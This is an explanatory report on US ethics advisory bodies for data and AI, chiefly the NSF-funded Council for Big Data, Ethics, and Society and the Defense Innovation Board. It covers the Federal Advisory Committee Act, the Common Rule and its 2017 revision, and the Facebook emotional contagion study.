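# US ethics bodies for technology: the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society and the Defense Department's AI ethical principles

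## Ethics advisory bodies and the kinds of rule a government can make

An ethics advisory body is a group, usually from outside government, that advises officials or researchers on ethical conduct in a particular field. In the second half of the 2010s, two American bodies did this for data and artificial intelligence (AI).

The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society was a group of scholars. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded it through a $299,840 grant to the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, budgeted from April 2014 to September 2016 (National Science Foundation, 2014). Most of the people on the Council's *Members* page held university posts, though a few worked for Microsoft Research. According to *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* (Metcalf, Keller and boyd, 2016), the Council aimed to bring social and cultural criticism to "big data"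 research, which joins large datasets that different people gathered for different purposes.

The Defense Innovation Board advised the Secretary of Defense. The Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016) allowed for up to 15 unpaid members with experience running large companies or developing new technology, and a budget of about $600,000 a year. The Board's best-known advice, according to Defense One (2026), was on cloud computing and ethics principles for military AI. The Secretary adopted five such principles by memorandum in February 2020.

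Neither body had legal powers, so the Council could not bind researchers and the Board could not bind the Defense Department.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Board did have legal status as a federal advisory committee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, describe such committees as a way for Congress, presidents and agencies to get expertise from outside the government. Many have been subject to the act since 1972. The act's current text, *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (U.S. Congress, 2022), limits them "solely" to advisory functions unless a statute or the President provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about their advice.

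Most of the act concerns openness. A committee may not meet until the agency has filed a charter for it. The government must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, its official gazette, and the public may attend and submit statements. The committee keeps detailed minutes. A federal employee must approve the agenda and attend the whole meeting, and can adjourn it. The head of an agency can close a session for certain legal reasons but must put them in writing. A committee created by an agency expires after two years unless an official renews it.

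Congress also included a narrow duty to respond. When a committee that advises the President submits a public report to him, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action they propose or why they propose none. This duty does not apply to the advice of a committee that advises a Secretary. The Board's 2016 charter said only that the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary "may act upon" its advice. The Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2020), filed two months after the Secretary had adopted the AI principles, uses the same words.

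In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth merged the Board with the Defense Science Board (Department of War, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The merger did not need a vote of Congress because the Board was a "discretionary" committee under the charters. The new panel works on "specific, written tasks" from three senior officials, so one of them would have to request any inquiry into the ethics of AI (Department of War, *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board*, 2026). Its three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026 was closed to the public (Department of Defense notice, 2026).

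Even this act is not straightforward to enforce. In *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, the Administrative Conference of the United States calls it an open question whether a private person can sue under the act itself. Most litigants have instead relied on the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Six kinds of text

The same sentence about ethics can stand in an expert report, a memorandum, a contract or an act of Congress, and its practical force changes each time. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds of text are these:

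| Text | Who issues it | Who can waive or withdraw it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | A committee or any group of experts | Officials can simply ignore it | Nobody |
| Secretary's memorandum | The Secretary | The Secretary or a successor | Superiors within the department |
| Department directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The same officials, by a waiver or a new version | Superiors within the department; an inspector general can report breaches |
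| Contract clause | The department and a supplier, together | Both parties by agreement; the department can also end the contract | Either party, before a court or a contract appeals board |
| Regulation | An agency using power that Congress gave it, usually after public comment | The agency, by making a new rule; officials can waive it only on the terms it sets | The agency, for example by withholding money; courts |
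| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Congress, by another statute; officials only where the statute allows | Agencies and courts; Congress, through its control of money |

The ranking mostly reflects how many people must agree before a text stops being binding. A new Secretary acting alone can cancel a predecessor's memorandum, but repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and, unless they override a veto, the President. A text's strictness and clarity are separate from its rank, since a statute can be vague and a directive very detailed.

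The Pentagon's AI ethical principles began as a memorandum. Within a department, a memorandum is an order, and staff who disregard it answer to their superiors, but it offers people outside very little. President Bill Clinton once used a memorandum to forbid agencies from running or funding secret research on people unless they had first put the federal rules on human research in place, and he gave them a year to do so. The U.S. Code reprints that memorandum, including a disclaimer near the end that it creates no right enforceable at law against the government. President Barack Obama closed a memorandum on another subject in almost the same words. A memorandum signed at the Pentagon is unlikely to offer outsiders more, since Presidents outrank Secretaries.

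A directive is more durable in practice because it is a numbered, standing policy that stays in force from one Secretary of Defense to the next until somebody cancels or rewrites it. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is the main example in the Pentagon's handling of AI. But a directive is still internal policy, and the officials who sign it can also rewrite it.

Contract clauses fit the ranking least well. A clause binds only the department and one supplier, so it reaches far fewer people than a directive, but either party can take the other to a tribunal over it. A clause that lets the Pentagon use a product for every lawful purpose has the same legal force as one that forbids a particular use.

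### Advice that became binding: the National Commission

Ethics advice has become binding American rules before, in medical and behavioural research. After a series of notorious abuses, Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in the *National Research Act* (1974). The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed its eleven members. Exactly five, one short of a majority, had to have done research on human subjects. Congress gave the commission two years for most of its work, which was to identify the basic ethical principles for such research, develop guidelines and recommend action to the Secretary.

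Like the Defense Innovation Board four decades later, the commission could only recommend, but the Secretary had to respond. Under section 205 of the act, he had 60 days after receiving a recommendation to publish it in the Federal Register and invite comments, then 180 days from publication to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. He had to publish any rejection with "an adequate statement of the reasons" and carry out any action he accepted "as expeditiously as is feasible".

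Section 205 therefore required the department to answer the commission publicly by a deadline, but left the Secretary free to reject its advice. Without such a requirement, the easiest way for an official to refuse advice is not to reply, because the official then has no position to defend and critics have no decision to attack. Neither the Council nor the Defense Innovation Board had a similar provision.

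Congress also applied pressure by restricting research funding. Until the commission had reported on fetal research, the Secretary could not fund research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, except to help that fetus survive. Delay therefore hurt both the department and scientists. Congress also required ethics review without waiting for the commission. The act gave the Secretary 240 days to issue regulations requiring any institution that sought certain federal research grants to have a review board. The commission's advice shaped how these boards would work.

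What followed shows how slow the process could be even with a clock running. The commission's recommendations on review boards appeared in the Federal Register on November 30, 1978, and drew about 100 comments. The department published a proposed rule on August 14, 1979. That was 257 days later, eleven weeks past the limit if one takes the proposal as the Secretary's decision, and section 205 attached no penalty to lateness. Three joint hearings with the Food and Drug Administration and about 400 more sets of comments came next. The Department of Health and Human Services (1981), in *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects*, finished the job on January 26, 1981. (The department had changed its name in the meantime.)

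It also rejected a major proposal from the commission and explained why, so anyone who disagreed could read the argument and contest it. The commission had wanted review boards to have authority over all research on people at an institution, whoever paid for it. In 1979 the department had proposed much the same for institutions that received its research money. Nearly 100 commentators responded to the idea, and most opposed it, some as an intrusion on academic freedom. The department's own lawyers found no clear mandate for it in the 1974 act. The Secretary limited the requirement to research that the department funded.

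The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's most famous text, the *Belmont Report*, in 1978. It names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Unlike most of the commission's earlier reports, it contains no specific recommendations for action by the Secretary. Instead, the commissioners asked the department to adopt the whole report as a statement of policy. On its own, the report was about as binding as any other published principles, and its practical force came from the statute and regulations around it.

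### The Common Rule and institutional review boards

Other agencies took up the 1981 regulations over the following decade. On June 18, 1991, seventeen years after the National Research Act, the Federal Register (1991) published a shared version, now known as the Common Rule. Fifteen departments and agencies issued it at the same time, and 18 had adopted it by 2001, according to the National Academies. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the Council, is one of them, according to a federal booklet posted by the University of Virginia (2023).

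*Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the current text of the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition, covers research on people that a participating agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines "research" as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A "human subject" is a living individual whom a researcher studies by intervening or interacting with them, or by using private information that can identify them. A company that pays for its own experiments on customers usually falls outside the regulation, unless another rule brings it in.

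The system works through institutional review boards, committees usually based at universities or hospitals. Each board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. A majority of the members present at a meeting must approve a study that needs full review before it can start. They check, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that people will give informed consent. The board can demand changes to a study, and can suspend one that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

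These boards have real power because university officials may not approve a study that a board has rejected, though they may stop one that it has approved. Under the statute that the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces, the Secretary also may not fund a proposal subject to this review until a majority of the board has recommended it.

The commission's three principles in the *Belmont Report* began as advice but now limit what an agency head may do. An agency head can waive parts of the Common Rule only if the substitute procedures are consistent with those principles. Unless a statute or executive order provides otherwise, the agency head must also give advance notice of the waiver, publish it and justify it. The agency head must also follow the principles when judging whether the rule covers an activity at all.

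The rule has large gaps, including some in the areas where the Council and the Defense Innovation Board were working. It does not count authorized operations in support of defense or intelligence as research, and each agency determines which operations qualify. The operational use of a targeting system would therefore not need a review board's approval, though a Pentagon-funded experiment on volunteers normally would. The rule also directs review boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, though many worries about AI concern such effects. Finally, it exempts the secondary study of identifiable information that is already public. Metcalf and colleagues argued that this exemption rests on a mistake about the source of the danger, because datasets that are harmless individually can expose intimate facts about people when combined.

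## The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, 2014–2016

The gaps in the Common Rule mattered more as federal money moved into data research. In March 2012, six federal departments and agencies committed more than $200 million to a National Big Data Research and Development Initiative, according to *The Policy Infrastructure for Big Data*, an essay Farnam Jahanian wrote while running the National Science Foundation's computing directorate. Most of the essay concerns what large datasets could do for science, medicine and traffic lights, but near the end Jahanian warns that seemingly harmless data can reveal personal information when combined with a second source.

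The Council seems to have grown out of the same push. On November 12, 2013, the White House science office and NITRD, the federal programme for research on networking and information technology, held an event in Washington where companies, universities and others announced scores of big-data projects. Six days later, VentureBeat's *The ethics of big data* (2013) reported that a council was forming. Turner's *Council to Address Big Data Ethics* (2015) reproduces the White House announcement, which named four directors and gave early 2014 as the launch date.

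In its award abstract, the National Science Foundation (2014) said it wanted to avoid repeating known mistakes and be better prepared for new ones. It hoped the Council would provide a model for handling the ethical, social and legal effects of big-data projects from the start, when researchers can still change the design. The Council was also meant to advise journalists and policy makers and to bring in younger scholars. The abstract did not give the Council any say over who received the Foundation's money.

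The grant, number IIS-1413864, was small by the standards of the field. In March 2014 the Foundation invited proposals for its main big-data programme, BIGDATA, and offered up to $23 million. Each project would get at least $200,000 a year for three or four years, according to the National Science Foundation's *Critical Techniques and Technologies for Advancing Big Data Science & Engineering (BIGDATA)* (2014). The Council received $299,840 for thirty months, about half the budget of the smallest project in the programme. Sylvia Spengler, the official who handled the Council's grant, was also a contact for the BIGDATA call.

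### Members and work

The four directors were danah boyd (who writes her name in lower case), Kate Crawford, Geoffrey Bowker and Helen Nissenbaum. boyd had founded Data & Society, and she and Crawford worked at Microsoft Research. Bowker was a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, and Nissenbaum directed the Information Law Institute at New York University.

The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society lists sixteen other members, including the computer scientists Edward Felten and Arvind Narayanan, the astronomer Alyssa Goodman, the geographer Matt Zook, law professors, a sociologist, and specialists in bioethics such as Eric Meslin of Indiana University. Nobody on the list worked for the Department of Health and Human Services, which was handling a revision of the Common Rule at the time, and Microsoft is the only technology company represented.

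Members met every quarter. Angie Waller posted minutes of three 2015 meetings on the Council's website. Between meetings, the Council reported on subjects such as the history of ethics codes, personal genomics, the use of student data, and the teaching of data ethics in fields from statistics to journalism. Its two staff were Emily Keller, the project coordinator, and Jacob Metcalf, a postdoctoral researcher.

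In September 2015 the Council tried to recruit a wider network. Its *Network Expansion Announcement* (2015) allowed anyone to nominate a researcher or practitioner, including themselves. Members would post on a Slack forum several times a month, take part in a focus group or interview, and comment on the Council's draft frameworks. Membership lasted a year and could be renewed. In return, members would get contacts, invitations to join grant proposals, and perhaps some paid writing.

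The Council also commissioned case studies for teachers, based on real dilemmas. One is about a YouTube engineer who considered violating good engineering practice to get around a storage limit on videos meant to prevent self-harm among LGBTQ youth. Another is about whether scholars may use data that hackers took from Patreon, a crowdfunding site.

The directors evidently hoped to continue. Their May 2016 white paper presents the views of the Council's "first cohort" and describes the network as still growing. But the project closed that summer, according to the Council's home page.

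### Why research ethics did not fit big data

Metcalf, Keller and boyd prepared the white paper from two years of discussions. Its main finding is that the rules and habits of research ethics no longer match how big-data research produces knowledge. Metcalf and colleagues gave several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Metcalf and colleagues objected to the Common Rule's exemption for public data because of the danger of joining datasets. To take an invented example, a file of bicycle-hire journeys without names and a public page where cyclists post their ride times each look harmless, but together they may show where a named person goes every Thursday evening. Whoever released the first file cannot prevent this by guarding it better, because the risk also depends on every other dataset that someone might combine with it. Metcalf and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to ask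 what people will or could do with data.

In their list of topics for future research, Metcalf and colleagues asked how to account for the risk of sharing a dataset when no one can know what other data it will later be combined with. A review board that judged data by their potential uses would face this problem with every application.

Consent raises a similar difficulty with time. A researcher normally asks for it once, before collecting any data, for a study with a stated purpose. Because storage is cheap, others can reuse the data years later for purposes nobody had thought of when the person signed. Metcalf and colleagues noted that even experts struggle to work out what they are agreeing to. Some scholars wanted to drop the consent requirement for studies that only use existing or passively collected data, while others wanted systems in which consent could change over time. Projects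 such as the Personal Genome Project asked volunteers to accept more exposure so that medical data could circulate freely.

A further reason is that research ethics developed around harm to individuals, such as pain or distress, while an analysis of combined data can harm a group. For example, it can give a company grounds to treat everyone in a neighbourhood as a bad risk, including residents whose data the company never held. Metcalf and colleagues wrote that university boards are not allowed to consider harm to society. The Common Rule's restriction is a little narrower, barring boards from weighing long-range effects, but it covers much of what worried the Council. A study may also impose a tiny risk on each of several million people, and the white paper offers no method for deciding when such a risk is too much.

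The last reason is that much data science falls outside the definitions that trigger review. According to Metcalf and colleagues, work on existing datasets often does not count as involving "human subjects", because nobody intervenes in a person's life, or as "research", because nobody collects new data in search of general knowledge. This oversimplifies the regulation, whose definitions can cover existing data. Such work more often escapes review because the data are public or contain no names, so the earlier point about joined datasets applies here too.

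Professional habits widened the gap. Data science drew on computer science, physics and applied mathematics, whose researchers had rarely needed ethics review because they studied systems. A mathematician can treat a network of friends and a set of quasars as the same problem. These fields so had little of the ethics training material that medicine and psychology had built up. What review existed was improvised, often by conference committees that saw a paper only after the research was finished.

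### The Facebook emotional contagion study

The white paper's main example is a Facebook experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, ran the experiment with two social scientists, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University at the time. They wanted to know whether emotions spread through written posts alone, without direct contact between people.

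For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the selection of friends' posts shown to each Facebook user. Some people saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. A word-counting program classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word, so no researcher had to read the posts. Each time a user viewed the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Omitted posts could still be seen on the friend's own page, and the experiment did not affect private messages.

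Both versions had a control group that lost a comparable share of posts at random. The two control groups had to lose different amounts because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. If a user lost a tenth of the positive posts, the matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts, compared with 2.24% for a tenth of the negative posts.

The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts showed slightly smaller changes in the opposite direction. The largest difference was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which the researchers could detect because each condition had around 155,000 people. They measured word use rather than mood, though they cited earlier work linking such word counts to how people say they feel.

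Nobody asked the users beforehand whether they would take part. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account, and that this was informed consent. Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* (2014) quoted the policy as it stood that June, when it allowed Facebook to use data for "internal operations", including testing and research. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch cited a *Washington Post* article that questioned whether the version in force in 2012 had covered research. Whatever its wording, a person who accepts a general policy does not learn that an experiment is under way, and so cannot decline to take part.

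The study's ethics review was also unclear, and the Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) set out the competing accounts. Cornell said that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results. The university's review board had therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people and that it did not need to review the study. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, had understood from the authors that the board had approved it as work on an existing dataset, and she decided not to second-guess the board.

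But a board that finds it need not review a study has not approved it. The description of the data as already existing is also hard to reconcile with the published paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's early role as "initial discussions". According to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, Michelle Meyer, an ethicist outside the university, agreed with Cornell's legal position that federal policy did not require the board to review the study.

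In July Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, added a formal notice to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) acknowledged that the journal required its authors to follow the Common Rule. But Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the rule when it collected the data, and the rule did not stop the Cornell researchers from using those data afterwards. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

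The journal could therefore point to Cornell, and Cornell to Facebook's independence, while no federal rule bound Facebook. Kramer said only that the company had always considered its research carefully and had been improving its internal review since 2012. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts that critics objected to the thin consent and the lack of meaningful third-party review.

The study fits only part of the white paper's argument. It illustrates weak consent well, along with a very small risk spread over a very large number of people. It has little to do with joined public datasets, since Facebook used its own private data. The people in the study also met the definition of human subjects. Interaction with people is enough, as the law professor James Grimmelmann noted on The Laboratorium (2015), and altering someone's News Feed looks much more like an intervention than like passive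 observation. The rule did not cover the experiment mainly because of who ran it and who paid for it. Better definitions alone would not have changed that. The government would have had to extend the rule to private companies, and in 1981 it had declined to cover even university research that it did not fund.

boyd thought that the whole argument about review boards missed the point. In the Social Media Collective's *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (2014), she observed that Facebook decides every day which posts people see, without oversight or informed consent. Suppose, she wrote, that the company learned from the study to show one negative post for every ten positive ones, where it had previously shown one for every three. That lasting change could affect users far more than the week of testing did. It might make Alice happier by hiding the troubles of her friend Bob, who needs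 support. A rule that covered only "research" would examine the experiment and ignore the product.

She was also scathing about review boards, which in her view mostly protect universities from liability and teach scholars that whatever passes the board is ethical. She proposed that companies set up ethics boards that include scholars and users and have access to every algorithm that could affect users. Companies would also give employees a safe way to report concerns. She doubted that most would do this voluntarily. Her later article, *Untangling research and practice*, again argues for an approach to ethics that treats corporate and research practices alike.

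Meslin, another member of the Council, was more worried about the backlash. He signed a letter in *Nature*, led by Meyer, warning that the harsh reaction could discourage valuable research. In Relias Media's *Special Report*, he said that attacking Facebook might push such work underground, since he imagined that virtually every social platform did something similar. boyd shared that fear and expected Facebook to respond by publishing less, leaving the public knowing even less about what the company did with its data. Five years after the uproar, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, still described the ethics of research on online platforms as unsettled.

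Metcalf and colleagues used the experiment to pose questions that existing review could not answer, without ruling on whether it was wrong. Internet companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to different users and compare the results. If the testing never stops, a review board has no obvious moment to step in. It is also unclear whether such a test counts as an intervention in someone's life when a newspaper's choice of headline does not.

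### The recommendations

The white paper makes eleven recommendations in three groups, on policy, teaching and building networks. An overarching recommendation is for every organisation with a stake in data ethics to create more room for discussion between ethicists, data scientists, regulators and the public. The recommendations vary widely in whether a particular person or organisation could carry them out.

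| Group | Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Make sure the Common Rule clearly addresses data science | The federal departments revising the rule |
| Policy | Encourage new forms of ethics review in universities and companies | Policy makers and business leaders in general |
| Policy | Assess ethics throughout a project, not only at the start | Nobody named |
| Policy | Put data ethics into National Science Foundation calls and grants | The Foundation's programme directors |
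| Teaching | Produce case studies of real dilemmas | Funders, publishers and others |
| Teaching | Build ethics into data science courses | Funders, and by implication universities |
| Teaching | Train librarians in data science | Nobody named |
| Teaching | Strengthen ethics work in professional associations | The associations, by implication |
| Networks | Create places where ethicists and engineers can work together | Funders, universities, employers and associations |
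| Networks | Develop ethics review bodies for industry | Companies, by implication |
| Networks | Set standards for sharing company data with researchers | Nobody named |

Only the recommendations on the Common Rule and on the Foundation's grants went to identifiable officials with direct power over rules or money, and those officials did not have to reply.

The paper's most practical advice was to the Foundation. The Council had looked at projects funded through BIGDATA and found little about ethics beyond the "Broader Impacts" section that every proposal had to include. Metcalf and colleagues suggested that calls for proposals tell applicants to discuss where their data came from, what it might disclose, and what harm could follow from combining it with other datasets. They reasoned that peer reviewers judge a proposal by what the call asks for, so mentioning ethics in the call would make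 it a legitimate basis for scoring projects. They also suggested that the Foundation hold ethics panels at the meetings grant holders must attend. In April 2016 the Council prepared a poster of its recommendations for one such meeting.

A related idea was to add ethics to the data management plan, in which applicants explain how they will store and share their data. Metcalf and colleagues reported that support for this seemed mixed. They also asked the Foundation to consider a new call for research on the ethics of data science, run jointly by its computing and social science directorates.

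They wanted projects to still pause for independent review, but with changes to who conducts it and when. A university review board usually sees a project before it begins, while a company often checks a product just before launch. Neither schedule suits a system that collects data constantly and changes every few weeks. Boards could bring in data scientists for particular cases, consider harm to groups and hear from the people affected. Companies could raise ethical questions during quality testing, and outside experts could audit algorithms.

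The teaching proposals are based on a survey of Council members and available courses, which found few case studies about problems that data scientists actually face. Metcalf and colleagues preferred true stories because invented ones tend to miss the complexity of engineers' decisions. Librarians, perhaps the least expected choice of ethics adviser, already help researchers with copyright, storage and access, so they are likely to hear about a doubtful dataset early. Professional associations had less reach. The Association for Computing Machinery had a code of ethics, but Metcalf and colleagues wrote that most computer scientists did not know it existed. Data scientists had no system of accreditation, so an association had little it could take away from a member who ignored its code.

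The white paper discusses several models of review for industry without choosing one. The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed "Consumer Subject Review Boards" to give users some say over how companies use their data, and other scholars favoured a combination of internal and external review. Industry leaders told the Council that they valued flexibility and did not want one strict standard for every team. Metcalf and colleagues conceded that voluntary review could be difficult to enforce if companies faced no consequences for ignoring it. This is a serious weakness, because a company would pay for such a board, decide what it saw and be free to close it.

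The advice on sharing company data has a similar problem. Researchers wanted access, but companies were wary because past releases of supposedly anonymous data had backfired. One option was to let researchers query a dataset without seeing it. Another was to vet each applicant, though that could favour elite universities. Metcalf and colleagues leaned towards an independent organisation like those that already help scholars use census data, but did not say who should create or fund it.

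### The disagreement over the Common Rule

Council members were divided on the largest question before them, whether data science should come under the Common Rule at all. Metcalf and colleagues reported this division but did not say who took which side or how many members were on each.

The white paper contains material that supports both including data science under the rule and excluding it. In favour of inclusion, the rule influences practice well beyond the research it governs, because it shapes the ethics training that most professionals receive at university. If the government excluded the whole field on the assumption that public data are safe, companies and universities outside the rule would have less reason to develop their own review. An independent check before work begins is also valuable even when the review board is imperfect.

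The argument against extending the boards' authority over data scientists is that the boards are poorly suited to the work. Social scientists had long complained that boards treated interviews and surveys as if the worst imaginable leak were likely. Boards offer little advice while researchers are designing a project, and they are supposed to disregard many of the wider effects that most concerned the Council. With more authority, they could burden data scientists with paperwork and still miss discrimination against a group.

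The members did agree that regulation should rest on sound evidence about the risks of public data, and that rules should focus on how people might use a dataset. They argued for both points in a public comment to the Department of Health and Human Services. This agreement was limited, because a regulator could accept both points and still have to decide whether a university board, a new kind of body or nobody should review a given project. Even the recommendation that the Common Rule "clearly" address data science leaves this open, since a clear and well-argued exclusion would satisfy it.

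Metcalf and colleagues instead put the question first among twelve topics for future research. They divided it into a philosophical part, about what researchers owe to the people in their data, and a practical part, about which regulations should apply. Other topics included how to measure the risk of harm from information and which kinds of ethics review work inside companies. In August 2017 the Foundation awarded $3 million, ten times the Council's grant, to PERVADE, a four-year research project in this area, according to Data & Society (2017), one of the six institutions involved. The project's leader, Katie Shilton, hoped to find the ethical practices and norms that could guide users of big data and inform regulation. The University of Maryland's *NSF Large Award on Pervasive Ethics* (2017) lists two veterans of the Council, Metcalf and Narayanan, among the team.

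## What became of the Council's recommendations

The Council could only persuade, so any effect it had came through decisions that other people made later, and some of them may have agreed with its recommendations without having read them. Its recommendation on the Common Rule is the easiest to trace because the government published a proposal, summarised the comments on it and gave reasons for the final text.

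### The 2015 proposal to exclude public data

The Department of Health and Human Services first asked for ideas on modernising the Common Rule in July 2011. On September 8, 2015, it and 15 other departments and agencies published a detailed proposal. Under the rule then in force, research on existing data was "exempt", meaning it received only a minimal check, if the data were public or the researcher recorded them without identifying anyone. The proposal would have moved this research into a new category, "excluded", with no check.

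The regulators argued that reviewing some research wastes time and money because the research poses so little risk and intrudes so little on anyone. They had grounds for wanting boards to do less. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, opposed the exclusion but described a notorious case of overreach. Researchers had asked intensive-care doctors to follow a checklist of accepted precautions when inserting catheters. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, yet the team faced penalties for not obtaining consent from every patient and practitioner.

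Thirteen people signed the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule*. They objected that the proposal judged a study by the status of its dataset, such as whether the data were public, even though the risk depends on what the data contain and what the researcher does with them. As an example, they cited New York City taxi records that a programmer had obtained through a freedom of information request. Analysts used them to work out which drivers were probably Muslim, how much celebrities tipped and who was likely visiting strip clubs.

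The taxi records are an awkward example, because the city had disguised the drivers' medallion numbers badly, and disguising them better would have prevented some of the damage. One of the analysts also worked for the company Neustar, where the Common Rule would not normally have applied, no matter how it treated public data.

Metcalf and Crawford had a better example in a 2016 study of the street artist Banksy. The researchers compared the locations of the artworks with places linked to a man whom a newspaper had named as Banksy: his former addresses, his wife's addresses, and places where he had probably gone to school and played football. They wrote that they had used only public data out of respect for his privacy, and that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford thought the board had probably allowed it because the data were public. If so, sending more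 studies to review boards would achieve little unless the boards also changed how they judged studies that use public data.

The letter explains the Council's internal split more fully than the white paper does. Some members wanted the Common Rule to exclude most data science outside medicine, because the rule's assumptions about research fit that work poorly. Others preferred to keep public datasets exempt rather than excluded, and hoped the government's planned standard tool for deciding exemptions could include questions about the risks of joining datasets. Both camps agreed that regulators should not justify either choice by calling public data inherently low-risk. But they acknowledged in a footnote that little research had measured the risk to any individual, so neither they nor the regulators had figures to establish how risky public data is.

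Metcalf and Crawford also questioned the rule's distinction between research and practice. The distinction matters in medicine because a doctor normally acts in the patient's interest, and patients need to know when the doctor is also pursuing a scientific result. Data scientists have no such relationship with the people in their data, and they experiment continually as part of their ordinary work. Michelle Meyer, the ethicist who had defended Cornell's legal position on the Facebook study, argued against burdening this kind of testing with research rules that didn't suit it. She noted that people scrutinise a change without asking whether the existing version was any better. Metcalf and Crawford agreed that the rules fit badly but still wanted enforceable standards. They thought medical researchers had earned the freedom to regulate themselves largely by accepting such standards.

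### The final rule of January 2017

The departments dropped the "excluded" category, and the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) lists research on public data among the exemptions again.

| Issue | 2015 proposal | The Council's comment | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of research on public data | Excluded | Members split between exempting it and leaving it outside the rule | Exempt |
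| Stated reason | Low risk | Any reason except inherently low risk | Review by a board "would not reduce the risk" |
| Basis for judging a study | Status of the dataset | Contents and intended use | Status of the dataset |
| How to decide that a study is exempt | Specified methods | Some members wanted the standard tool to ask about joined datasets | No specified method |
| Reuse of identifiable private data collected for other purposes | Exempt if people had prior notice | Notice must be of good quality | No exemption based on notice alone |

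The Council got part of what it wanted, but probably not by itself. About 50 commenters, whom the Federal Register summary does not name, discussed the exclusion. Many wanted an exemption instead, and many did not want researchers to decide whether their own work qualified. Other specialists also pressed the government on privacy. EPIC (2016), a privacy group, complained that the proposal repeatedly put research interests ahead of people's privacy and autonomy. Privacy Tools Project (2016), a group of data-privacy researchers at Harvard, sent separate comments the same day. The Council may have helped to defeat the exclusion, but the published record does not distinguish its influence from that of the other commenters.

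The members who favoured exempt status also lost much of what they had hoped to gain from it. The departments dropped the requirement to decide exemptions in specified ways, which would have guaranteed that someone asked about joined datasets. They also dropped a plan for standard privacy safeguards.

In the new justification, the departments no longer relied on public data being harmless, and elsewhere in the document they acknowledged that the misuse of information can cause significant harm. But they did not explain why a board could not reduce the risk, for instance by telling a researcher not to combine two datasets or not to publish a name.

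The final rule is stricter on public data than the proposal but looser than the rule it replaced. The exemption for public data used to cover only data that existed when a study began, and it now also covers data collected later. Data that a company sells to anyone who pays a fee count as public too. A researcher who relies on the separate exemption for data recorded without identifiers must not try to re-identify anyone. One commenter asked the departments to extend that ban to public datasets, but they did not.

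The exemption remains in the current text of the Common Rule, so it also covers AI research. The rule lets a federally funded team train a model on public posts, even posts under people's real names, without a review board's approval. Often the question of exemption doesn't arise, because boards don't consider the work to be research on human subjects. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reported that boards such as Stanford's take this view of studies of algorithms. A study in which volunteers talk to a chatbot is more likely to need review, because the researchers are interacting with people. Companies that pay for their own research remain largely outside the rule. The departments dropped a proposal to extend the rule to clinical trials without federal funding.

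### The Foundation's grants and later research

The Council had also asked the National Science Foundation to put ethics into its calls for proposals. Five years later, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) observed in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders, including the Foundation, tended to ask only about benefits to society. Applicants could mention risks but had little to gain from doing so. Individual calls may have asked for more, but the Foundation's general criteria did not include the change the Council had recommended.

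The Foundation did keep funding discussion of the subject. In September 2016, a few months after the Council closed, it paid for a two-day workshop in Arlington, Virginia, to prepare for a call for projects linked to its regional big-data hubs. The organisers' report, *NSF Workshop on Collaboration as Big Data Ethics*, cites Metcalf and Crawford on what counts as human-subjects research when researchers can remove names from a database. It also recommends bringing engineers, social scientists, officials and affected communities together, much as the Council had. The citation shows that the organisers knew the article, but their enthusiasm for collaboration could have had many sources.

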